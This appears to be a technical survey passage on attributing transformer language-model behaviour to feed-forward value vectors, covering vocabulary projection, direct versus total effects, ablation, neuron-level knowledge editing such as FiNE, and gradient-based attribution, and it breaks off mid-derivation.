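# Attributing model behaviour to value vectors in transformer feed-forward layers

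## Value vectors and what it means to attribute behaviour to them

A value vector is a list of numbers, fixed after training, that a feed-forward layer of a transformer uses to build its output. Transformers are the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models, and each of their feed-forward layers holds hundreds or thousands of value vectors. For each piece of text, the layer multiplies every vector by a newly computed number and adds up the results. Attributing a behaviour to value vectors means working out how much each vector contributes to it. The behaviour could be an insult or a correct answer about a baseball player. Researchers would like to use such attributions to correct a fact or remove a harmful behaviour without retraining the whole model, since a value vector is small enough to change by hand.

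The name "value vector" is unfortunate because "value" has other meanings. Attention layers, the other main part of a transformer, also have "values", but the model computes those anew from each text, whereas a value vector is a parameter. Value vectors are also unrelated to human values in the moral sense.

### The layer as a weighted sum

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation that follows as a series of additions to that vector. The running total at each token is called the residual stream. An attention layer adds information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward layer then adds a vector computed from the current token's vector alone. After the last layer, the model rescales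 the total and multiplies it by the output embedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This produces the logits, one score for each possible next token, which the softmax function converts into probabilities.

The feed-forward layer's own contribution is a sum as well. Leaving out bias terms, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write it in a form equivalent to

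$$FF(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i).$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input at one token, $k_i$ is a key vector, $v_i$ is the matching value vector, and $f$ is a nonlinear function. In the model they studied, $f$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. $m_i$ is the coefficient, which many papers call the neuron's activation. A neuron consists of a key vector, its coefficient and its value vector.

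The words "key" and "value" come from an older design, the neural memory, which compares an input with a set of keys and returns a weighted mix of the matching values. Geva and colleagues point out that the only difference between the two designs is that a neural memory passes its coefficients through a softmax, which makes them sum to one, and a feed-forward layer does not. In a feed-forward layer, one coefficient can therefore be large without making the others smaller, and hundreds of them can be large at the same token.

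Ferrando and colleagues use a symmetry argument to justify treating the neuron, rather than some other direction in the layer, as the unit. Without $f$, the layer would be two matrices in a row. One could rotate the coordinates between them, undo the rotation in the second matrix, and get identical outputs from a different set of vectors, so there would be no reason to prefer one set over another. Because $f$ acts on each coordinate separately, such a rotation would generally change the outputs. This makes a neuron more likely than an arbitrary direction to mean something by itself, but doesn't guarantee it. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, note that a neuron usually encodes several entangled concepts, as expected under superposition, where a model represents more concepts than it has neurons.

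### Gated layers and negative coefficients

Most current models use a slightly different layer. According to Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prox*, gated layers have largely superseded the older kind, and the variant called SwiGLU is the most widely adopted. A gated neuron has two key vectors, gate and up, and its coefficient is a product:

$$m_i = s(x \cdot \mathrm{gate}_i)\,(x \cdot \mathrm{up}_i).$$

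Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral use SwiGLU, in which $s$ is the SiLU function, $z \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$. Google's Gemma models use GeGLU, in which $s$ is GELU, $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) gives both formulas. The output is still $\sum_i m_i v_i$.

The activation function and gating determine whether a layer can subtract value vectors or only add them. ReLU never returns a negative number, so an ungated ReLU layer can only add them. SiLU and GELU dip slightly below zero for moderately negative inputs, SiLU to about −0.28 and GELU to about −0.17, so an ungated GELU layer can subtract a small amount of a value vector. In a gated layer, the second factor, $x \cdot \mathrm{up}_i$, can have either sign and any size, so the layer can subtract a value vector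 as strongly as it can add one.

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose value vector points away from the token "again". With a positive coefficient, the neuron makes "again" less likely. But after the word "once", where "again" would be a natural continuation, the gate factor is slightly negative and the up factor is positive, so the coefficient is negative and the neuron makes "again" more likely.

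They also note that flipping the signs of both the up vector and the value vector leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. Doubling the up vector and halving the value vector also has no effect. So whether a gated value vector promotes or suppresses a token depends on its coefficient and can't be determined from the vector alone.

Whether a neuron is active also becomes a matter of degree in a SwiGLU layer. In a ReLU layer, a neuron whose coefficient is zero contributes nothing, and the rest can be counted as active. In a SwiGLU layer, hardly any coefficients are exactly zero, though most are small. Liu and colleagues found that the coefficients in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, were sharply peaked around zero. When they kept only the largest 30% of coefficients at each token, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by less than 3% in most of the models they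 tried. Even 30% leaves many value vectors to consider. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists Qwen3-8B with 36 layers of 12,288 neurons each, for a total of 442,368 value vectors.

Some of the newest designs complicate the plain sum. DeepSeek (2026), the Chinese AI company, describes V4 models whose feed-forward layers consist of many small "expert" layers, with a router that sends each token to a few of them. If the router does not select an expert, that expert's value vectors effectively have coefficients of zero. The V4 models also replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones, which every layer mixes using matrices that depend on the input. The sum still holds if one treats those matrices as fixed, but each value vector's contribution goes through all the later mixing before it reaches the output, so one can no longer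 simply add it to the final total.

### The key-value memory study

Much of the interest in value vectors goes back to experiments by Geva and colleagues. Their model had 16 layers of 4,096 neurons each, 65,536 in all, and was trained on text from Wikipedia. They randomly chose ten keys from each layer, for a total of 160. For each key, they computed the coefficient on every prefix of every sentence in the training text, where a prefix is the sentence up to some token. They kept the 25 prefixes with the highest coefficients. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns among these prefixes, counting only patterns that recurred at least three times.

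They found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered 65–80% of the prefixes. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were superficial, such as prefixes ending in the word "substitutes". From layer 10 upward, more of them concerned meaning. For example, the top prefixes of one key in layer 16 were all about television shows.

Three out of 25 is a lenient threshold. One annotator judged each key, and the study includes no random sets of prefixes annotated in the same way, so it is hard to know how many patterns an annotator would find by chance. The top 25 prefixes are also extreme cases from a corpus of over 100 million tokens, so they reveal little about the moderate coefficients that a neuron has on ordinary text.

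Geva and colleagues tested the value vectors automatically. They multiplied each one by the output embedding matrix (vocabulary projection), took the token with the highest score, and checked whether that token followed the key's top prefix. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. From layer 11 upward the agreement rate rose to about 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. In one striking case, the highest-scoring token for a value vector in layer 15 is "part", which is also the next word after 92% of its key's top 50 prefixes.

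A rate several thousand times above chance is clearly not an accident, but even in the upper layers, more than 96% of value vectors fail the test. The test is strict because it compares a single token with a single prefix, and a vector can fail it and still favour sensible words. Still, as far as this experiment shows, only a minority of neurons fit the picture in which a key recognises a context and its value vector supplies the next word.

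The last part of the study, which matters most for attribution, used 4,000 prefixes from held-out text. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons had non-zero coefficients, so each output was a sum of hundreds of value vectors. In every layer, the top token of that sum differed from the top token of every individual value vector in at least about 68% of cases. When some vector did agree with the sum, the next token was a common word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time. Most predictions therefore can't be attributed to a single value vector, and any credit the layer deserves has to be divided among the vectors in the sum.

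### Three questions behind the word "locate"

Geva and colleagues measured what value vectors write (add to the residual stream) and when neurons are active. They did not remove a value vector to see how the prediction changed. How much a particular behaviour depends on a particular vector is a separate question, and the verb "locate" tends to hide the difference. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), groups vocabulary projection, ranking neurons by coefficient size, ablation and gradients as "localizing methods", although they measure different things.

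A good model continues the prompt "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" with "baseball". Suppose some value vector writes the names of sports and has a large coefficient whenever the text concerns athletes. One can check the first property from the parameters alone and the second by running the model on a lot of text, without considering any particular behaviour. But neither property establishes whether the model would still answer "baseball" without this vector. Twenty other vectors might write the same words, or a later layer might cancel most of what this one adds. Conversely, a vector in an early layer may favour no recognisable words but still supply something that later layers depend on.

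The question about dependence has no answer until one has fixed a target score, a set of prompts and a comparison state.

The target score is the single number under study, such as the log-probability of "baseball" or the logit of "baseball" minus the logit of "football". Whether a value vector contributes to the answer can depend on which score is used. For example, a vector that raises the logits of all sports' names equally makes "baseball" more probable, because it raises that word relative to words that aren't sports, but it adds nothing directly to the difference between the two logits. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) follows a sensible order: it states the score, checks that the score tracks the behaviour of interest, and only then attributes it.

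The prompts matter because a behaviour covers more than one output. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, scored every feed-forward neuron in five models, between 229,376 and 350,208 per model, on 1,000 prompts for each of six tasks. For each prompt they selected the top 10% of neurons, then measured what share of these were also selected for at least half of the task's prompts. The median was about 4%. For whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, one of their two scoring methods gave 89%. The neurons selected for one prompt are therefore a poor guide to those selected for another. An average over many prompts is steadier, but it can describe a mixture that matches no single prompt well. Still, on most tasks, setting the coefficients of the few shared neurons to zero hurt accuracy more than doing the same to an equal number of random neurons.

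The comparison state is the baseline against which the vector's contribution is measured. One can ablate the vector, by setting its coefficient to zero or to its average over many texts, or substitute the coefficient from a different prompt. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses substitution. It pairs each input with a counterfactual one that calls for a different answer, and uses the logit difference between the two answers as the score. Suppose the sports vector has a coefficient of 2.0 on the Honus Wagner prompt and 1.9 on the same prompt about a footballer. Setting the coefficient to zero addresses why the model names a sport at all, and the vector may look essential. Substituting the footballer coefficient addresses why the model names baseball in particular, and the vector hardly matters because its coefficient barely changes.

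### Direct and total effect

Even with all of that settled, "how much it matters" can mean two things. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, borrow the distinction from the theory of causal inference. Write $T$ for the target score, $m_i$ for the coefficient on the prompt and $m_i'$ for the coefficient in the comparison state. The total effect is the change in the score when one swaps the coefficient and lets every later layer respond:

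$$TE_i = T(m_i) - T(m_i').$$

With this order of subtraction, a positive effect means that the vector supports the behaviour. (McGrath and colleagues subtract the other way round.)

The direct effect is the part that travels straight to the output, with all later layers held at what they originally added. If the target score is the logit of token $a$ minus the logit of token $b$, then for a value vector at the last token of the prompt

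$$DE_i = \frac{(m_i - m_i')\; v_i\, G\,(u_a - u_b)}{\sigma},$$

where $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the two tokens' columns in the output embedding matrix, $G$ holds the learned weights of the final rescaling step, and $\sigma$ is the number by which that step divides, fixed at its original value. With $\sigma$ fixed, the logits are linear in whatever the layers add, so direct contributions sum to the logits exactly. At earlier tokens the direct effect is zero, because only attention can carry anything from one token to the next.

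McGrath and colleagues compared the direct and total effects of layers in a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. The two measures disagreed in most layers, and the direct effect was often larger, although one might expect removing something useful to also disrupt whatever relies on it. When they ablated attention layers in the middle of the model, later layers changed what they added and restored roughly 70% of the lost logit. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effects. These figures are for entire layers, and a single value vector may behave differently.

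Holding $\sigma$ fixed can also misstate a vector's effect, because a real ablation changes the final rescaling. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that for attention heads, this change alone can offset around 30% of the direct effect on average. That figure comes from tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, with extreme values capped.

Measuring total effects by ablation takes a separate run of the model for every value vector, and Qwen3-8B has over 440,000 of them. A single backward pass, the calculation used in training, gives the derivative of the target score with respect to every parameter at once. But each value vector in Qwen3-8B consists of 4,096 parameters, so scoring a vector still requires combining the scores of its parameters.

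## Reading what a value vector writes

A value vector doesn't change from prompt to prompt, so one can study it without running the model. The standard technique, vocabulary projection, shows which tokens the vector would make more or less likely if it went straight to the output. It takes little enough compute to apply to every value vector in a model, and multiplying the result by the neuron's coefficient gives the simplest attribution score. The projection leaves out the vector's effects through later layers, which account for most of the influence of many vectors.

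### Vocabulary projection

Multiplying a value vector $v_i$ by the output embedding matrix gives a score for each token $w$ in the vocabulary. The score is the dot product $u_w \cdot v_i$, where $u_w$ is the token's column in the matrix. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) sorted tokens by this score and found a vector in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, whose highest-scoring tokens include "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers" and "sushi".

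A vector's lowest-ranked tokens can be informative too. Yu (2023) examined the vectors that affect the prediction "Paris" after "The capital of France is" in a 16-layer model. Most of the helpful vectors had city-related words among their top ten tokens, but some unhelpful ones had such words among their last ten. Someone reading only the top tokens would have missed that these unhelpful vectors were related to cities.

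On a particular prompt, the vector adds $m_i\,(u_w \cdot v_i)$ to the logit of $w$, ignoring the final rescaling. The dot product, which Geva and colleagues call the static score, is fixed after training and differs between tokens. The coefficient $m_i$, which they call the dynamic coefficient, depends on the prompt but is the same for every token. It sets how strongly the vector acts, and its sign determines whether the vector favours the top or the bottom of the list of tokens ranked by dot product, but it can't otherwise change their order.

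### From scores to odds

Let $x$ be the residual stream before the neuron adds its contribution. If one projects $x$ to the vocabulary and applies the softmax, token $w$ has probability

$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{e^{u_w \cdot x}}{\sum_t e^{u_t \cdot x}}.$$

Adding $m_i v_i$ multiplies the numerator by $e^{m_i (u_w \cdot v_i)}$. The denominator changes as well, but it is the same for all tokens, so it cancels when one compares $w$ with another token $t$:

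$$\frac{p(w \mid x + m_i v_i)}{p(t \mid x + m_i v_i)} = \frac{p(w \mid x)}{p(t \mid x)} \; e^{m_i (u_w \cdot v_i) \,-\, m_i (u_t \cdot v_i)}.$$

Suppose a neuron has a coefficient of 2, and its value vector has a static score of 0.5 for "baseball" and 0.1 for "football". The contributions are 1.0 and 0.2, so the odds of "baseball" against "football" grow by a factor of $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.2.

A value vector can raise a token's logit and still lower its probability, so Geva and colleagues are not quite right that a positive contribution raises a token's probability and a negative one lowers it. Yu and Ananiadou (2023) showed this in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* with a vocabulary of four tokens. Logits of 1, 2, 3 and 4 correspond to probabilities of 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64. If a vector contributes 6, 4, 4 and 4, every logit rises, but the last three tokens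 become less probable, with the last one falling to 0.53. Contributions of 3, 1, 1 and 1 have exactly the same effect, because adding an equal amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a token's score matters only relative to the scores of competing tokens.

### The annotation experiment

People can find a pattern in any list of thirty words if they look long enough, so a few striking examples prove little. Geva and colleagues ran a controlled test on ten value vectors sampled from every layer of two models: 160 from WikiLM, the 16-layer Wikipedia model of the 2020 key-value memory study, and 120 from a 12-layer GPT-2. Graduate students in language processing read the top 30 tokens of each vector and marked any pattern that covered at least four of them. They also annotated ten random vectors with the same mean and standard deviation as the real ones.

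In WikiLM, the patterns covered 55.1% of the top tokens of real vectors and 22.7% of those of random vectors. In GPT-2, the figures were about 37% and 16%. The real gap is probably wider than these totals show. WikiLM's vocabulary is full of names, which the annotators could count as a pattern. They found no semantic or grammatical pattern in WikiLM's random vectors, so names must account for the entire 22.7%. In GPT-2, semantic patterns covered 24.9% of the tokens for real vectors and 4% for random ones.

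The standard was loose, though. In the study's worked example, an annotator assigned 24 of the 30 tokens to "positions/directions", including "Then", "lead" and "upperparts", and three to "naming", one fewer than the instructions required. Geva and colleagues think their figures are too low, since annotators saw the words without context and many tokens are rare words or fragments. The comparison with random vectors is still fairly convincing evidence that real value vectors tend to favour related words. It is much less certain how many of them do, since 45% of WikiLM's top tokens and 63% of GPT-2's fitted no pattern.

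Reading the output of a whole layer worked much worse. Once the annotators set aside stopwords and punctuation, patterns covered 19.7% of the top tokens in WikiLM and 11.8% in GPT-2, slightly less than for random vectors. This fits the earlier finding that a layer's top token rarely matches that of any single vector in the sum. Adding hundreds of vectors whose top tokens are more or less coherent produces a vector whose top tokens are incoherent. That is a good reason to read vectors individually, but the model uses the sum, where a concept that is obvious in one vector may disappear.

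Some value vectors also have large effects for reasons unrelated to any particular concept. Between 1% and 2% of the vectors made the most extreme contributions to whichever token was leading at the time. These vectors promote very common tokens or, in the upper layers, very rare ones. They act mostly near the start of a text or when the next token is easy to guess. Geva and colleagues suggest that the rare-token vectors may serve to keep the ranking of the leading candidates unchanged, in which case it would be a mistake to take their top tokens literally.

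Each annotation took 8.5 minutes on average. At that rate, one person would need about thirty working years to annotate Qwen3-8B's 442,368 value vectors. Avrahamy and colleagues propose using the kurtosis of the projected scores as a substitute. Kurtosis is high when a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest lie close to the average. They tested it on vectors that other researchers had identified as carrying a single concept. The median concept vector had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. The test is somewhat circular, because the concept vectors were already known for their clear vocabulary projections. Still, kurtosis can sort a large model's vectors into those worth reading and those that probably aren't.

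### Turning the reading into a score

The simplest score is the direct logit contribution, $m_i\,(u_w \cdot v_i)$. With the final rescaling included, it is the direct effect defined earlier, for a single token's logit and a comparison state of zero. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, make one useful correction. They subtract from $u_w$ the average column $\bar{u}$ of the output embedding matrix:

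$$\frac{m_i \, v_i \, G \,(u_w - \bar{u})}{\sigma}.$$

A vector that raises all logits equally then scores zero, as it should.

Yu and Ananiadou take the competing tokens into account more fully. Let $r$ be the residual stream just before the feed-forward layer adds its output. Their score is the increase in the answer's log-probability when one adds the neuron's contribution to $r$ and projects the result as if the model ended there:

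$$I_i = \log p(w \mid r + m_i v_i) - \log p(w \mid r).$$

Writing out the softmax shows how this relates to the direct logit contribution:

$$I_i = m_i\,(u_w \cdot v_i) \;-\; \log \sum_t p(t \mid r)\, e^{m_i (u_t \cdot v_i)}.$$

The subtracted term measures how much the vector raises the scores of all tokens on average, with most weight on tokens that are already likely. In the four-token example, the first token's direct contribution is 6 in one case and 3 in the other, but $I_i$ is 1.8 in both.

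Yu and Ananiadou score a vector by the increase in log-probability because a vector adds very little probability to a token that is still unlikely, even if it multiplies the token's odds many times. Scoring by probability would therefore favour the last few layers. To check this, they moved in 60 equal steps from the last token's initial vector to its final one. The answer's log-probability rose roughly in a straight line over the first 40 steps, whereas its probability did so only over the last 20. In Llama-7B, ranking neurons by probability increase selected them from layer 23 upward, while ranking by log-probability increase selected them from layer 17 upward.

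They then compared eight scores on sentences whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. They used 1,350 sentences for GPT-2 large and 3,141 for Llama-7B, all with the correct answer among the model's top ten predictions. For each sentence and score, they set the parameters of the ten highest-scoring feed-forward neurons to zero and ran the model again. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer afterwards, so a lower figure means that the neurons chosen by that score mattered more to the answer.

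| How the ten neurons were chosen | GPT-2 large | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Log-probability increase | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Probability increase | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Log-probability from the neuron's contribution alone | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Coefficient size ÷ rank of the answer in the projection | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| 1 ÷ rank of the answer | 5.8% | 18.1% |
| Length of the value vector | 7.1% | 21.3% |
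| Coefficient size × length | 8.1% | 22.6% |
| Coefficient size | 8.6% | 22.9% |

Removing just ten of Llama-7B's 352,256 neurons cut the correct answer's probability by more than half. Removing the neurons with the largest coefficients instead made the correct answer slightly more probable, presumably because many of them supported competing words. Zhang and colleagues describe ranking by magnitude as a "first-pass" screening tool, but even that seems to overstate its usefulness for individual facts.

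The differences among the top three scores are small. The comparison doesn't include the plain direct logit contribution, and the closest entry applies a softmax to the neuron's contribution by itself. It also omits gradient scores and scores obtained by ablating neurons one at a time, as Yu and Ananiadou acknowledge. So the experiment establishes that a neuron's coefficient and its projection are both needed, but it can't show that log-probability increase is the best score available.

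The totals are also easy to misread. For the language questions in Llama-7B, the scores of all feed-forward neurons add up to 2.5, and those of the top 100 neurons add up to 6.4. Yu and Ananiadou regard the two totals as similar across the six types of question. But the positive scores alone add up to 77.4, so negative scores cancel nearly all of them. The remaining 350,000 neurons have a small total because their positive and negative scores offset each other, so the small total isn't evidence that they are idle. The scores also aren't properly additive, even with the logarithm. When Yu and Ananiadou scored entire feed-forward layers on the same questions, the total was 1.74 rather than 2.5.

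### Editing the vectors that score highest

FiNE, the editing method in *Precise Localization of Memories* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), uses the direct logit contribution, without the final rescaling, to choose which value vectors to edit. To change the answer to a question, it ranks the neurons outside the last three layers by their contribution to each token of the old answer and takes the top five per token, or about 20 neurons for a typical fact. An optimiser then learns a small vector to add to each chosen value vector, so that the model gives the new answer.

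The chosen vectors are often easy to read. For the fact that the actress Pooja Hegde is a citizen of India, the top neuron in GPT-J, an older open model, favours "Delhi", "Bhar", "Gujarat", "Laksh" and "Mumbai". One of the neurons chosen in LLaMA-2 favours "Indian" and "India" but also "Indiana", so it may reflect spelling as much as the country. Both vectors concern India in general, and their projections contain nothing about Pooja Hegde.

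On a standard set of counterfactual edits to LLaMA-2, FiNE produced the new answer 99.9% of the time, compared with 98.7% for ROME, an editing method that alters a whole weight matrix. The methods differed more in their side effects, as other facts about the same subject stayed unchanged 92.6% of the time with FiNE and 49.1% with ROME. For instance, when Pan and colleagues used ROME to change Jean Smart's occupation from actress to cello teacher, the model also gave her birthplace as the Czech Republic. With FiNE, it still gave Seattle. FiNE changed about 97,000 parameters per edit, against 45 million for ROME, though the model's text was somewhat more repetitive after FiNE edits.

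Most of FiNE's precision seems to come from changing only a few vectors, whichever they are. When Pan and colleagues repeated the edits with randomly chosen neurons and kept everything else the same, the edits to LLaMA-2 still succeeded 98.9% of the time, and other facts about the subject survived 89.4% of the time. Choosing neurons by reading their value vectors helped mainly when a question used another name for the subject. The new answer then appeared 89.8% of the time, compared with 73.9% for random neurons. In GPT-J, this selection also raised the basic success rate from 85.6% to 99.8%.

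### Searching the projections

Because static scores never change, software can compute them once and index them. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) presents a graphical tool that does this, building on the earlier LM-Debugger. A user types a keyword and gets the value vectors whose projections favour it. In one such search, Geva and colleagues needed less than five minutes to pick out ten vectors with tokens such as "safe" and "thank". They then used these vectors to make GPT-2's output less toxic.

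KnowledgeDebugger can also trace a single prompt. For each layer, it shows the top tokens in the residual stream before and after the feed-forward update, and the ten value vectors with the highest activations. The user can switch one of these vectors off by setting its coefficient to zero, or on by raising the coefficient to the layer's maximum. Given the table above, this list is a better guide to which neurons are active than to which ones support the answer.

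Benz and colleagues used the trace to examine a ROME edit at layer 17 that changed Elon Musk's birthplace in GPT-2 XL from South Africa to Germany. In the original model, "South" became the leading token at layer 42. In the edited model, "Germany" was the leading token by layer 24. The edit produced the requested answer, but apparently through a different computation from the one the model had used for the original fact.

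### Where the reading goes wrong

The output embedding matrix is made for the residual stream after the last layer, and the same direction may have a different role in earlier layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth? (2025)* therefore uses the tuned lens, which learns a separate linear map and offset for each layer and applies them before projecting with the output embedding matrix. Even with this correction, common words dominate the early layers' predictions, and later layers mostly replace them with words that suit the context.

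An early projection can also be right by accident. When Benz and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL a prompt that placed the Space Needle "in downtown", the token "Seattle" was among the top ten in the residual stream as early as layer 3. When they reworded the prompt so that "downtown" no longer came at the end, "Seattle" did not appear that early. The model had probably matched "downtown" with "Seattle" because the words often occur together, before it used the building's name.

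Yet Geva and colleagues found readable value vectors in every layer, including layers where the 2020 study had found almost none that predicted the next word. The two results are compatible, since a coherent list of words need not be a prediction. Early vectors may be readable because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output tokens. An early vector may resemble a group of input words to which later layers respond, and its projection will then list those words even if the vector does little to make the model produce them. With this in mind, Avrahamy and colleagues study layer 4 of Gemma-2, which also shares its matrix, but only layers 18 and 22 of Llama-3.1.

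FiNE provides some indirect evidence that depth affects how informative projections are. When Pan and colleagues restricted the choice of neurons to layer 5 of LLaMA-2, the edited model gave the new answer 73.7% of the time when the subject was referred to by another name, about the same as with random neurons. With layer 20, it did so 87.3% of the time. This difference would be expected if projections from layer 5 held little information about the fact, but it may also arise because editing works differently at different depths.

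Normalisation causes a subtler problem. The learned weights $G$ in the final rescaling change the order of the tokens, although the division by $\sigma$ doesn't. Geva and colleagues projected GPT-2's value vectors with and without normalisation and found that the two sets of top 30 tokens overlapped by 64.5% on average. They divided the number of shared tokens by the number of distinct ones, so this means roughly 23 of the 30 tokens were shared. A reader would usually recognise the same concept in both sets, but the score for a specific token could change considerably, so a careful calculation includes the learned weights.

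The normalisation steps between layers have their own weights, which can greatly change a feed-forward layer's effect. In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) measured how feed-forward layers alter the influence of each input token on the residual stream. They found that feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 have unusually large values in a few coordinates, and that the next normalisation step tends to shrink those coordinates. When they ignored the 1% of coordinates with the smallest normalisation weights, the measured effect of the feed-forward layers fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Much of what a layer writes may therefore be scaled down before the next layer uses it, and a projection through the final normalisation does not show this.

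Finally, a negative coefficient reverses the ranking of tokens. This can happen in ungated layers too: Geva and colleagues sometimes found negative coefficients among the ten largest contributions in a layer of GPT-2. The direct logit contribution and the log-probability increase account for this because they include $m_i$ with its sign. A list of top tokens leaves out the sign, as does the score in the table that divides coefficient size by rank. Under that score, a neuron that strongly suppresses the answer scores as high as one that promotes it.

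### Vectors that act through later layers

No correction to the projection can reveal how a vector affects later layers. *Steerable but Not Decodable (2026)* describes a parallel case outside the feed-forward layers, that of function vectors. Researchers extract these vectors from a model as it performs a task, then add them to the residual stream to make the model perform that task on new inputs. The study projects each one to the vocabulary and counts how many of the top 50 tokens are correct outputs for the task. As the title indicates, a vector can steer the model without passing such a test.

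For value vectors, Yu and Ananiadou offer a way to find some of these indirect contributors. Suppose neuron $j$ in a late layer promotes the answer. In an ungated layer its coefficient is $f(x \cdot k_j)$, and $x$ is itself a sum of everything that earlier layers have written at that token. Leaving normalisation aside, an earlier neuron $i$ at the same token therefore contributes

$$m_i\,(v_i \cdot k_j)$$

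to the product that sets the later coefficient. Yu and Ananiadou call neuron $i$ a "query neuron" if this number is large. The calculation resembles vocabulary projection, except that it compares the value vector with a later neuron's key vector instead of a token's column in the output embedding matrix. Yu checked the effect of normalisation in a 16-layer ReLU model and found that the inner products with and without it were close to proportional. Llama-7B's neurons are gated, so there a single inner product captures only part of the influence.

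Yu and Ananiadou define attention neurons similarly, inside the attention heads. Late feed-forward neurons depend mostly on attention neurons in the middle and upper layers, which depend mostly on feed-forward neurons in the lower and middle layers. When Yu and Ananiadou removed the 1,000 highest-scoring query neurons from the lower feed-forward layers for each sentence, the probability of the correct answer fell by about 95% in both GPT-2 large and Llama-7B. Removing 1,000 random neurons lowered it by about 1%.

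However, they could interpret only a few of the query neurons by projecting them to the vocabulary. The list of top tokens for one neuron in layer 7 of Llama-7B includes "Belgium", "Ireland", "Vienna" and "Czech", but most of the lists had no recognisable theme. The late neurons that promote the answer directly were mostly readable. Searching the projections for words related to the answer would therefore have missed most of the early neurons on which the answer depended.

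These early neurons may still be less specific than the experiment suggests. Removing 1,000 important neurons from the lower layers could damage the model's processing of the sentence in general, and random neurons are a weak comparison because most of them matter little for any prompt. A better control would test whether the model still answers other questions correctly without the same neurons.

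Chen and colleagues extend the backward step to the whole model with a method called UNPACK. It starts from each component's direct logit contribution and passes the credit back, layer by layer, to the earlier components that activated it, until it reaches the input tokens. On a task in which GPT-2 small must identify which of two people receives an object, UNPACK recovered all three connections between attention heads that earlier researchers had found by intervention. But they tested it on attention heads and input tokens, and the basic version has a weakness for single value vectors because, after the first step back, it divides a feed-forward layer's credit according to the neurons' activations alone, so a neuron can receive credit just for being active.

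## Estimating a vector's total effect

Ablation captures a vector's effects through later layers, which vocabulary projection leaves out. However, it requires one model run per neuron, and most of the methods below are designed to get a similar answer with less computation.

Indirect contributions are too common to ignore. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 100 web documents, cut to 128 tokens each, to find the neuron in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that contributed most to the logit of the actual next token. In the first layer, this neuron was at an earlier token more than half of the time, where its direct effect on that logit is zero by definition.

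### What to put in the coefficient's place

Setting the coefficient to zero requires no other data. But some neurons have coefficients well away from zero on nearly all text, and later layers have adapted to those values during training. Zeroing such a neuron puts the model in a state that rarely or never occurs otherwise, and this may cause part of the damage, regardless of what the neuron does on this prompt.

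Replacing the coefficient with its average avoids most of this problem, because the constant part stays. The result depends on which texts go into the average. If they are all phrases like "The secretaries near the cars", the average coefficients still encode that a verb is due, and omit only whether it should be singular or plural.

Counterfactual replacement gives the most specific estimate, but someone has to write the pairs of prompts. Pairs are easy to write for grammar and much harder for an open-ended behaviour such as flattery, where it is unclear what the matching prompt would be.

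Ablation takes the same number of runs whichever replacement one chooses, and more if one treats the coefficient at each token separately. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 feed-forward neurons, so testing each one separately at every token of a twenty-token prompt takes more than nine million runs. Ablation is therefore practical for checking a few hundred candidates, but not for finding them.

### Coefficient × gradient

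If the target score $T$ changed in a straight line as one coefficient moved from the comparison state $m_i'$ to its actual value $m_i$, the slope at any point would be enough to calculate the total effect:

$$TE_i \approx (m_i - m_i')\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial m_i}.$$

This is the first-order Taylor approximation to ablation. With a comparison state of zero, it becomes $m_i\,\partial T/\partial m_i$, the coefficient times the gradient. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes the version for pairs of prompts, which needs two forward passes for the coefficients and one backward pass for the gradients, however many neurons there are. Nanda takes the gradient on the counterfactual prompt, while some later studies take it on the original one. These choices can give quite different scores if $T$ is curved.

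The gradient has a simple relation to vocabulary projection. The layer adds $m_i v_i$ to the residual stream, so raising the coefficient by a small amount $\varepsilon$ shifts the stream by $\varepsilon v_i$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the target score with respect to the residual stream just after the layer. Then

$$m_i\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial m_i} = m_i\,(v_i \cdot g).$$

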